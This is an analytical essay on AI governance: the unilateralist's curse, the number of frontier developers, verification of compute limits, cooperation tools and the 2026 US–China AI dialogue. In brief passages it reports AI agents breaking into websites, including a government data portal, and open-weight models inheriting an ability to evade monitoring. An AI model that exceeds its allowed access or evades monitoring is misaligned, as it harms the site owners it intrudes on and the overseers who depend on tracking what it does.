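*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly take the unilateralist's curse to afflict all agents, including rational ones. Bostrom and colleagues' own analysis supports this objection. A rational agent can estimate the act's value given that everyone else has declined to do it. Similarly, experienced bidders in auctions lower their bids because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

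In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four people each estimate the value of an act that is as likely to be good as bad. Each should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. The higher threshold cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%. It also cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with an act worth +1, from almost 100% to 94%.

The correction requires each judge to know roughly how many others could act and how large the errors tend to be. Pooling the estimates would work better. If five judges acted only when their average estimate was positive, the act worth −1 would go ahead about 1% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing information can itself be the dangerous act, and that people with the same facts often still disagree.

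*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent has mostly turned out well in the past. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity, under which people should hold back when others could act too. If acts are usually beneficial, holding back prevents more good than harm. The curse is therefore a poor general guide to innovation. It is a better guide where a mistake would be very large and irreversible, because the benefits of many successful acts can't make up for one that ends civilisation.

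AI developers also have reasons to go ahead that the unilateralist's curse does not cover. AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, lists several in an introduction to AI governance. The first company to deploy a powerful system may expect to take most of the market, and it collects the gains while bearing only a small part of the risk. Suppose a deployment earns a company 10 and carries a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000 to the world. The world's expected loss is 50, but a company that bears 2% of it expects to lose only 1, so it deploys. A company that considers itself safer than a rival may also hurry to deploy first, for fear that the rival would be careless.

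### How many actors are there?

The calculation's ten actors roughly match the number of companies near the frontier of AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven American and Chinese developers in its 2025 AI Safety Index. Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the highest-placed freely downloadable models in one popular ranking that August, makes eight. The exact number depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count.

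Their precautions differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the index's grades for managing extreme risks, in which no company scored above a D and two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, scored zero.

A small group of governments could watch every company that trains frontier systems, but those companies aren't the only actors who could cause a disaster. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can remove a model, which puts off many casual users, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The publisher also can't make anyone install a repair for a flaw, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can repair it for everyone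 at once.

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models shows how soon a capability that closed developers guard could reach everyone else. Estimates of this gap are all short.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
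| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Prominent benchmarks | Less than a year |

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, based the first figure on an index that combines results from many tests. It later found that the average gap since January 2026 was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a longer lag in cyber capability. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports no visible sign yet of closed models pulling away.

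The top open-weight model in Epoch's cyber comparison is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which the 2025 index graded under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The company's zero in that index may no longer describe its precautions. Still, a developer near the bottom of a safety ranking can lead in making a sensitive capability available to everyone, and other developers' caution can't undo the release. The lag gives defenders a few months to prepare, but cooperation between governments usually takes much longer.

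### Scarce chips and strong defences

Few actors can train frontier models because training needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Blomquist and colleagues say that AI development capabilities are highly concentrated and that most risks may come from a handful of countries. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium limited the number of nuclear powers in the same way. Bostrom suggests restricting access in biology too, by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

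The concentration of chips gives governments a strong reason to expect few independent frontier developers, but a weaker reason to expect few possible users, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The chip argument is therefore strongest for disasters that happen during training or need a very large computing cluster, and weakest for misuse of an already released model.

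Defence can also stop a single actor from causing a catastrophe. In the ten-actor calculation, a defence that stops four of every five disasters cuts each actor's risk from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster from 40% to just under 10%. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that close once protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. AI Safety Fundamentals similarly argues that the most dangerous period may be the time between learning to build powerful AI systems and learning to build them safely, since safe systems might then make society more resilient.

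How much defence helps depends on the harm. A hospital that restores its records from a backup can recover from a cyberattack no matter who launched it. A contagious pathogen is harder to defend against, because a country with poor defences can let it spread to others. Defenders may also need an AI system as capable as the attacker's, which favours them only while attackers lack access to the best models.

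### Harms that need many actors

Most recorded AI harms are far from catastrophic. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents, including car crashes, unfair hiring decisions and leaks of personal data. They classify these harms as individual and local risks, well below their threshold for a catastrophe, which is about 10% of the world's population.

They also describe larger, systemic risks that could arise even if no AI system misbehaves. Automation could make many people's work worthless to employers. AI-generated content could make it hard to tell what is true, and people could lose skills by leaving more of their thinking to machines. Each decision to adopt an AI tool may be sensible for the person or company that makes it, even if the decisions together cause harm, as in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario.

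Cumulative harms follow the summation rule, so partial cooperation reduces them and no single actor can prevent that by refusing to join. If a hundred companies contribute equally to a harm and sixty of them halve their contributions, the total falls by 30% even if the others do nothing. By contrast, if sixty of a hundred actors who could each start a pandemic alone halved their risk of doing so, the overall risk might fall little if the other forty included the most reckless. The hundred companies still have an incentive to let others make the cuts, as in any summation problem.

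Some harms require more than one careless actor but far fewer than all. AI Safety Fundamentals describes a catastrophe caused by many businesses that deploy moderately capable, misaligned systems but still make up a small fraction of all businesses. Governments could tolerate a few careless actors in such cases but would have to keep the number below the threshold for disaster.

### When one actor's risk affects another's

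The 40% figure assumes that the ten actors' disasters are independent. If they are not, and each actor's risk is 5%, the chance of at least one disaster could be anywhere from 5%, if a common cause makes all ten fail in the same years, to 50%, if no two disasters ever occur together. When developers share methods, 40% is more likely to be too high than too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies building on the same open-weight model inherit its flaws, including weaknesses to attack and any ability to evade monitoring.

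Shared mistakes also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If half the variance in each judge's error comes from a source common to all five, the chance that at least one approves the act worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%. If all the judges make the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single judge. Consulting the others would then help less, because they would all be wrong together.

Competition can link the actors in a worse way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each competitor has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The competitor with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding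 disaster.

The winner's level of safety depends on its lead in capability and on enmity, e, which measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and the second-placed competitor would give up all its safety to win. The leader can then keep only as much safety as its lead. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to 1.

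If e and μ are both 1, two competitors have an average lead of one-third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. With ten competitors, the average lead is one-eleventh and the chance is 91%. The winner alone causes the disaster, but its rivals make it more likely by following closely. The model is very simple. It treats safety purely as a delay and assumes that disaster destroys the whole value of winning. Even so, it changes the advice from the ten-actor calculation, because reducing the number of competitors also changes how carefully the remaining ones behave. Slowing only the leader would shorten its lead and raise the risk, while slowing all its rivals would lengthen the lead and lower the risk.

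An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Careful developers would then have a commercial reason to help careless ones or put pressure on them, much as the keener agent in the weakest-link model gains by paying part of the reluctant agent's costs. Trout also finds that overconfidence is common in young industries with many venture-backed start-ups, so the companies that most need this pressure may be the least likely to recognize that they need it.

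## Which uses of AI for cooperation need every party?

Some AI tools for cooperation are useless if one party refuses to take part, while others help whoever uses them. Harms vary in a similar way, with one careless actor mattering more for some kinds than for others. We can tell the two kinds of tool apart by asking how much the other parties would still benefit if one stayed out.

When one party leaves, the others' benefit follows one of four patterns. Suppose ten parties take part, each gains 100, and one of them leaves. Under a unanimity rule, the other nine get 0. Under a summation rule, the benefit shrinks in proportion, and they get 90 each. Under a threshold rule that requires eight parties, they still get 100 each. A second departure would change nothing, but a third would bring them to 0. If each party's gain depends only on its own use of the tool, the others keep their 100 however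 many leave. Removing one party can't distinguish this last case from a threshold, so the test may need repeating with more parties removed.

The answer also depends on which party leaves, so the test applies only to relevant parties, whose absence could undo the result.

### Verifying a limit on AI training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the computation used to train AI models, to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks before it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict by current standards, since they estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

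*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such rules into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the models produced by a party's declared computing came from the data and code it named, and that they have the required properties. Inspectors must also confirm that the party left no computing undeclared, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

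Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Security features built into AI chips could log what the chips do. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and power meters and other sensors could show how hard the chips are working. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. To check a declared training run, for example, inspectors could repeat part of it on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also use the power readings to see whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did.

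Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes cryptographic proofs of training as still needing research, and cites an estimate that high standards of physical security could take several years to reach. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could evade the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

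If a state with large data centres stays out, the benefit of the limit eventually disappears. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor might take a couple of years to catch up. The delay therefore depends on how far behind the most advanced outsider is. Baker and colleagues point out that one-sided restraint can also leave a state at a strategic disadvantage.

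Rules about how people use chips are harder to verify than rules about large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that classifies the work running on monitored chips as permitted or prohibited. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a few unmonitored clusters would be enough to defeat this method, and it gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor virtually all of the relevant clusters.

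### Who could undo the limit?

The number of relevant parties depends on how many actors have enough chips to break the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four include a ban on training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used in training. The table shows how long H100 clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit if each chip ran at half that speed.

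| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 634 years |

Under the looser limit, only an actor with roughly 100,000 chips could break the agreement within a year, while under the stricter one an actor with 100 chips could. A strict limit keeps the permitted models weaker, but it requires many more actors to comply.

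Small clusters are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling plants that look too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 chips, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin because it comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

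The chip supply chain can reduce the number of parties an agreement needs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The few governments with authority over these companies could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if tracking failed. A state that lacks a large stock of chips and has no way to buy more can't undo the agreement's limits, so the agreement doesn't need its signature.

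This could leave a handful of states, and Scher and colleagues give only the United States and China seats on the initial executive council. A deal between two states is enough to hold the limit only if they can keep everyone else from breaking it. Scher and colleagues believe the two states could do this by offering others security and access to AI infrastructure, imposing sanctions, or suppressing dangerous projects outside the agreement.

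*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of its models against theft. But with rivals only months behind, the United States would have little time to use its lead and little room for error.

Control over new chips doesn't affect those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI dataset that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those could form a thousand hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to break the stricter limit in under a month. Hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out.

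Agreement among a few states also stops being enough as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. Better algorithms get the same result with less computation, so negotiators would have to lower the limit over time to keep it effective. Developers are also learning to train models across scattered machines with slow connections, and eventually perhaps on consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse a tracking scheme that does not cover those cards, and they expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the tracking of new chips does. Once that search fails, the relevant parties include anyone who can hide a small cluster, and many of them may be private groups that no government can sign for.

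Politics could undo the reduction even sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026. China has reason to resist a scheme that depends on American control of chips China wants to buy.

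### Monitoring, mediation and arbitration

Confidential monitoring can work between two organisations, whatever others do. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how it might work. Organisation A wants to convince organisation B that it has kept a promise without showing B its files. Together they hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through A's data and requests anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both organisations a report on its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the auditor's servers delete A's data.

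If either organisation refuses, both lose the benefit, but nobody else loses anything. Ten organisations form 45 pairs, so one organisation that refuses every deal removes nine pairs, or a fifth. The group's total benefit shrinks roughly in proportion. If all ten have instead promised to keep to the same training limit, and each will do so only while the others do, one refusal could end the agreement for everyone, even though the auditor works exactly as before. The aggregation rule for monitoring therefore depends on the agreement it supports.

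Forethought considers confidential monitoring one of the harder tools to build, because it must be very reliable even when the organisation being audited tries to deceive it. Forethought suggests modest early uses, such as verifying a company's finances for investors without disclosing the accounts.

Mediation is closer to current technology. In Forethought's design, an AI system holds short private interviews with 3 to 300 people and maps where they agree and disagree. It then proposes a statement or next step and revises it until it has wide support. Forethought notes that the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system, already did a version of this.

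How much an absence matters depends on the group's decision rule. If one of 300 people doesn't take part, the proposal will be slightly less representative. If the group needs a quorum, the process still works as long as enough people remain. In a dispute between two parties, though, either can end the mediation by leaving.

Forethought describes negotiations in which AI delegates learn what each party wants and a neutral mediator hears their private information and looks for a deal everyone would accept. A party can stay in this process and still damage it by misleading the mediator, and Forethought points to impossibility theorems which imply that this will sometimes be the party's best strategy. Counting the participants can therefore overstate how many are cooperating.

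AI systems may have to bargain on behalf of their developers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that systems built separately may have different standards for an acceptable deal, so one could reject an offer that another considers fair, even if the result is a destructive conflict. Developers could reduce this risk by training their systems to be compatible or by building one joint system. A joint system avoids bargaining between systems only if every developer takes part. By contrast, two developers who make their systems compatible reduce the danger between them even if a third declines, although the third could still come into conflict with both.

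In automated arbitration, parties to a contract agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator reads the contract, gathers records, interviews each side and issues a decision with its reasons. Either side can pay to appeal. In some versions, a neutral account holds money from the start and pays it out according to the decision.

Arbitration needs both parties to a contract, while other contracts are unaffected. Forethought notes that the legal system must recognise and enforce the decision, or the contract must be able to carry it out itself. A court could therefore undo the benefit by refusing to enforce decisions, so it is also a relevant party unless the neutral account already holds enough money to settle the dispute. States have no such court above them, so they would depend much more on terms that enforce themselves.

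Tools that work for any willing subset of parties can also help that subset act against everyone else. Forethought warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Requiring every party to take part slows cooperation, but it also protects people whom the others would prefer to leave out.

### Hotlines, forecasts and tools for one user

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says the channel would first require each government to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.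 He expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed a plan for a direct alert channel between the US and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

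Two states can exchange warnings over a hotline only if both take part, but no third state can make the hotline useless by staying out. If ten states shared a network and one left, the others would lose mainly the warnings about incidents in that state, so the benefit would shrink in proportion. Even a one-way warning has some value. The recipient can disconnect a hospital's computers before an attack spreads, and the sender is less likely to be accused of a deliberate attack. When companies conceal incidents, their governments can't warn other states about them.

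A hotline would not require either government to slow down or admit inspectors, which may be why it was achievable while a training limit was not. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

AI forecasting tools can help a single government plan, whether or not others use them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also describes how trusted systems with strong track records could bring different parties' expectations closer together. This second benefit grows with the number of parties that trust the same forecasts. Shared expectations could ease the mutual doubt that leads to bad outcomes under a weakest-link rule. However, a forecast that others will probably cheat would make cooperation less likely.

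Some tools help only their user, and they help just as much if no one else adopts them. A company can use AI to find weaknesses in its own network, and a negotiator can use it to prepare for a meeting. Forethought argues that people can often speed up helpful tools on their own, while delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus. But a tool that one party can install alone may still work only if everyone uses it. Forethought lists systems that screen for attempts to make pandemic viruses, but if one supplier of made-to-order DNA doesn't screen its customers, a malicious buyer can go there.

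The table applies the test to each tool.

| Tool | Benefit if one relevant party stays out | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of a limit on AI training | Vanishes, after a delay while the outsider catches up | Every actor able to break the limit |
| Confidential monitoring | Vanishes for that party's deals; shrinks in proportion across a group | Both sides of each deal |
| Mediation | Vanishes in a two-party dispute; survives above a threshold if the group has a quorum | Both disputants, or a quorum |
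| Automated arbitration | Vanishes for that party's contracts; stays the same for other contracts | Both sides, plus a court or a neutral account |
| Incident hotline | Vanishes on a two-state line, except for one-way warnings; shrinks in proportion on a larger network | At least two states |
| Forecasting | Stays the same for planning; shrinks in proportion for shared expectations | One user for planning, several for shared expectations |
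| Uses that help the user alone | Stays the same | One user |

### The odds that everyone joins

Suppose ten parties each have a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that all ten join is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while the chance that at least eight join is 93%. With only two parties, the chance that both join is 81%. For a 90% chance that all ten join, each would need to be about 99% likely to join.

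A threshold helps much less when the parties are reluctant. If each has a 70% chance of joining, at least eight of the ten join only 38% of the time, and all ten join 3% of the time.

In practice, each state's decision to join depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Baker and colleagues expect states to refuse limits on their own AI if they can't trust others to accept the same limits. Powerful states can also change what others stand to gain or lose. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China, acting together, to attract nearly every other state.

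In a variation on the example, two leading states each still have an independent 90% chance of joining. Each of the other eight parties has a 99% chance of joining if both leaders do, and a 52% chance otherwise. Each party's overall chance of joining is still 90%, but the chance that all ten join rises from 35% to 75%. The chance that at least eight join falls from 93% to 82%, because the others are now less likely to join if either leader stays out. Influence of this kind improves the odds for a tool that needs every party but worsens them for one that needs only most.

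Recruiting nine parties may also make the tenth less likely to join, because a lone outsider gains more by racing ahead when more of the others hold back. If exactly one of the ten refused each time, and each was equally likely to be the one, every party would join 90% of the time but all ten would never join together.

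## Is harm likely to arrive before cooperation does?

Even if every party is likely to join a scheme eventually, the last may join too late to prevent a disaster. If any one actor can cause the disaster and the scheme works only once every relevant party has joined, the last party has to join before the first actor does the damage.

### The first of five and the last of five

Suppose each of five actors could cause a disaster, and each one's chance of doing so in a given week stays the same however much time has passed. The time until each actor causes a disaster then follows an exponential distribution. If that time averages two years for each actor and the actors are independent, five actors cause disasters at five times the rate of one, so the first disaster comes after 2/5 = 0.4 years on average, or about five months.

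Now suppose the same five actors are also deciding whether to join a scheme, again with independent waits that average two years. The first one joins after 0.4 years. Four remain, and the time they have already waited makes no difference, so the next one joins after another 2/4 = 0.5 years. Adding up the steps gives the average wait for all five:

2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 4.6 years.

Waiting for the last party takes two of those years. If the scheme needed only four of the five parties, the average wait would be 2.6 years.

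With two parties, the first harm comes after one year on average and the last signature after three. The chance that both sign before either does harm is one in six. At the start, the next event is equally likely to be a signature or a harm. Once one party has signed, only one signature remains but either party could still do harm, so the signature comes first one time in three. The chance of both steps is ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. This assumes that signing doesn't restrain either party until both have signed.

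| Parties | First harm, on average | Last party joins, on average | Chance that all join before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4 years | 4.6 years | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.2 years | 5.9 years | Below 0.001% |

### What breaks the argument

The calculation assumes that each actor takes as long on average to cause a disaster as to join, but the two waits could easily differ. With five actors, the first disaster and the last signature come at the same time on average if each actor takes about 11 times as long to cause a disaster as to join. With two actors, three times as long is enough. Gaps of that size are plausible. The 5% yearly risk in the earlier ten-actor example corresponds to an average wait of 19.5 years, so five such actors would cause their first disaster after 3.9 years on average. If each took two years on average to join, all five would join before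 the first disaster 36% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the two waits are equal. This improvement comes entirely from changing the ratio between the waits, which nobody knows.

Parties also copy one another. Suppose each remaining party joins at twice its original rate after one party has joined, at three times that rate after two have, and so on. The average wait for all five falls from 4.6 years to 1.5, and the chance that they finish before any harm rises from 0.4% to 6%. Imitation can't speed up the first party because it has nobody to copy. If harm is initially as likely to happen as a first party is to join, even instant imitation gives cooperation only a 50% chance of coming first.

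A warning event, which frightens everyone without ruining anyone, could lead all the parties to join at the same time. If warnings came once a year on average and each led every remaining party to join immediately, the average wait for all five would drop to just under a year. There were real warnings in 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The hacks made a US–China channel for reporting AI incidents look more urgent, but neither government responded by limiting training.

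A warning can also set the parties against one another. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Finally, the parties that matter may be few and may negotiate together. According to a White House statement reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. They signed the pledge in late September, about four months before the standards are due. If six companies decided independently, each after an average wait of two years, it would take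 4.9 years on average for all of them to join.

The comparison makes the companies look better than it should, because the pledge is voluntary and requires much less of them than a limit on training would. It also leaves out Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that some Chinese models are behind the leading American ones but are capable enough to "cause some real trouble".

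A larger group would take longer to cooperate, but its size would shorten the wait for harm far more than it lengthened the wait for cooperation. Asked whether the US–China dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If a scheme needed all 193 UN members, the wait for the last to join would average 11.7 years, only about twice the wait for ten. If each of the 193 could cause a disaster, the average wait for the first would be less than four days. Few schemes need every member, so this case is an upper extreme.

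### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A High rating means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical rating means that it could open new ones. The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began the release two days later.

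The seven months between the two ratings separate two judgments by OpenAI about what its models could do, and don't measure how long harm takes to arrive. The company described the February rating as a precaution. It also limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

Those controls work only while the capability stays on OpenAI's servers. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capability implies that freely downloadable models could match Astra in March or April 2027. From then on, OpenAI would no longer control how many actors could use the capability.

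### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have been working on cooperation for longer. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates their last official AI dialogue before this year to May 2024, and finds the gap of more than two years that followed remarkable for the two leading AI powers. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

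The first round took place in the United States in September. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (udn) names Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the round's chairs. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the White House and Chinese State Council texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

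Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In comments published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

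The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

How slow this looks depends on the starting date. On 10 November, the agreement on the channel was less than seven weeks old, the decision to hold talks was about six months old, and the last dialogue under President Biden had taken place two and a half years earlier. The most natural comparison with OpenAI's seven months starts in May, when the two leaders decided to hold talks, so the two timelines are about equally long.

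The two governments move at this pace on trade too. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a US–China Board of Trade, which also grew out of the May summit, held its first meeting on 13 November, nearly two months after the AI dialogue began.

The two timelines differ much more in results than in length. In seven months, OpenAI's models moved up a full step on the company's danger scale. In six months, the two governments held one round of talks and agreed to create a way to send warnings.

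### What November produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account contains nothing on the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account by the following day, according to HeadTopics.

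In a press briefing on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

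The wider summit did produce a leaders' declaration, a "Shenzhen Outlook" and separate papers on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). The APEC leaders adopted their declaration unanimously, so unanimity need not be slow when a text asks little of those who sign it. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia issued a separate declaration that covers UN reform, petroleum, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

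udn reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants. Even if that round settled every open question about the channel, the two countries would have taken six months to go from deciding to talk to having a working channel.

### Tools or political will?

A cooperation scheme starts to work once its tools are ready and every required party is willing. If the tools for a training limit were ready in 2028 but the last government became willing only in 2030, finishing the tools three months sooner would not start the scheme any earlier. If the governments were willing in 2028 but the tools were not ready until 2030, finishing them three months sooner would start the scheme three months earlier. With five actors that each carry a 5% yearly risk, three months without protection means about a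 6% chance of disaster.

Politics and administration delayed the incident channel. Governments have run hotlines since the Cold War, and this one needed no new AI system. In the same month, Washington showed how quickly a government can act alone. On 16 November it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, and HeadTopics reports that the rule took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met.

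Statements from both sides of the Pacific suggest that deeper cooperation faces the same obstacle. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was not "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In an AFP article carried by The Straits Times, Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even on trade, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the two governments to begin with easier subjects such as agriculture, partly to build trust, according to The Straits Times.

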